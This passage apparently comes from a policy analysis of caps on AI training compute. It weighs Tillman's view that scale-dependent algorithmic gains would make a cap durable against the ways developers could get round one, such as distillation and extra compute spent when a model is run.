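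If many gains depend on scale, this erosion could be slower. The 3x rate comes from a period of rapidly growing compute, and a cap would stop that growth. Tillman concludes that a cap might work better than its supporters expect, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary. If the rate fell to 1.7x a year, the cap in the table would hold for 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

Tillman draws the opposite conclusion about plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. One such plan, AI 2040, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035. Larger runs would make scale-dependent advances easier to notice, so governments would struggle to keep researchers from discovering them. He argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now stand out, because it might still beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x.

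His argument for relying on a cap is weaker than the measured halving suggests, because that halving applies to pretraining loss. Nobody has measured how much gains from post-training depend on scale, and better data might keep improving models of a fixed size. Some gains, such as those from certain kinds of data filtering, are larger in small runs. Developers facing a permanent cap would also have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well in runs just below it.

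Distillation is a particular problem for a cap on training compute, because it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one with far less compute than the larger one needed. Forecasters of frontier progress often leave distillation out because it can't take the most advanced developer beyond what existing models can do. But a government that imposes a cap also wants to prevent others from reproducing existing capabilities with little compute.

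Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time they run the model. *GATE* assumes that running a model with 10 to 100 times as much compute can substitute for training it with about 10 times as much, within limits. A model trained with just under 10^24 FLOPs might then perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^25, without breaking a limit that applies only to training compute.
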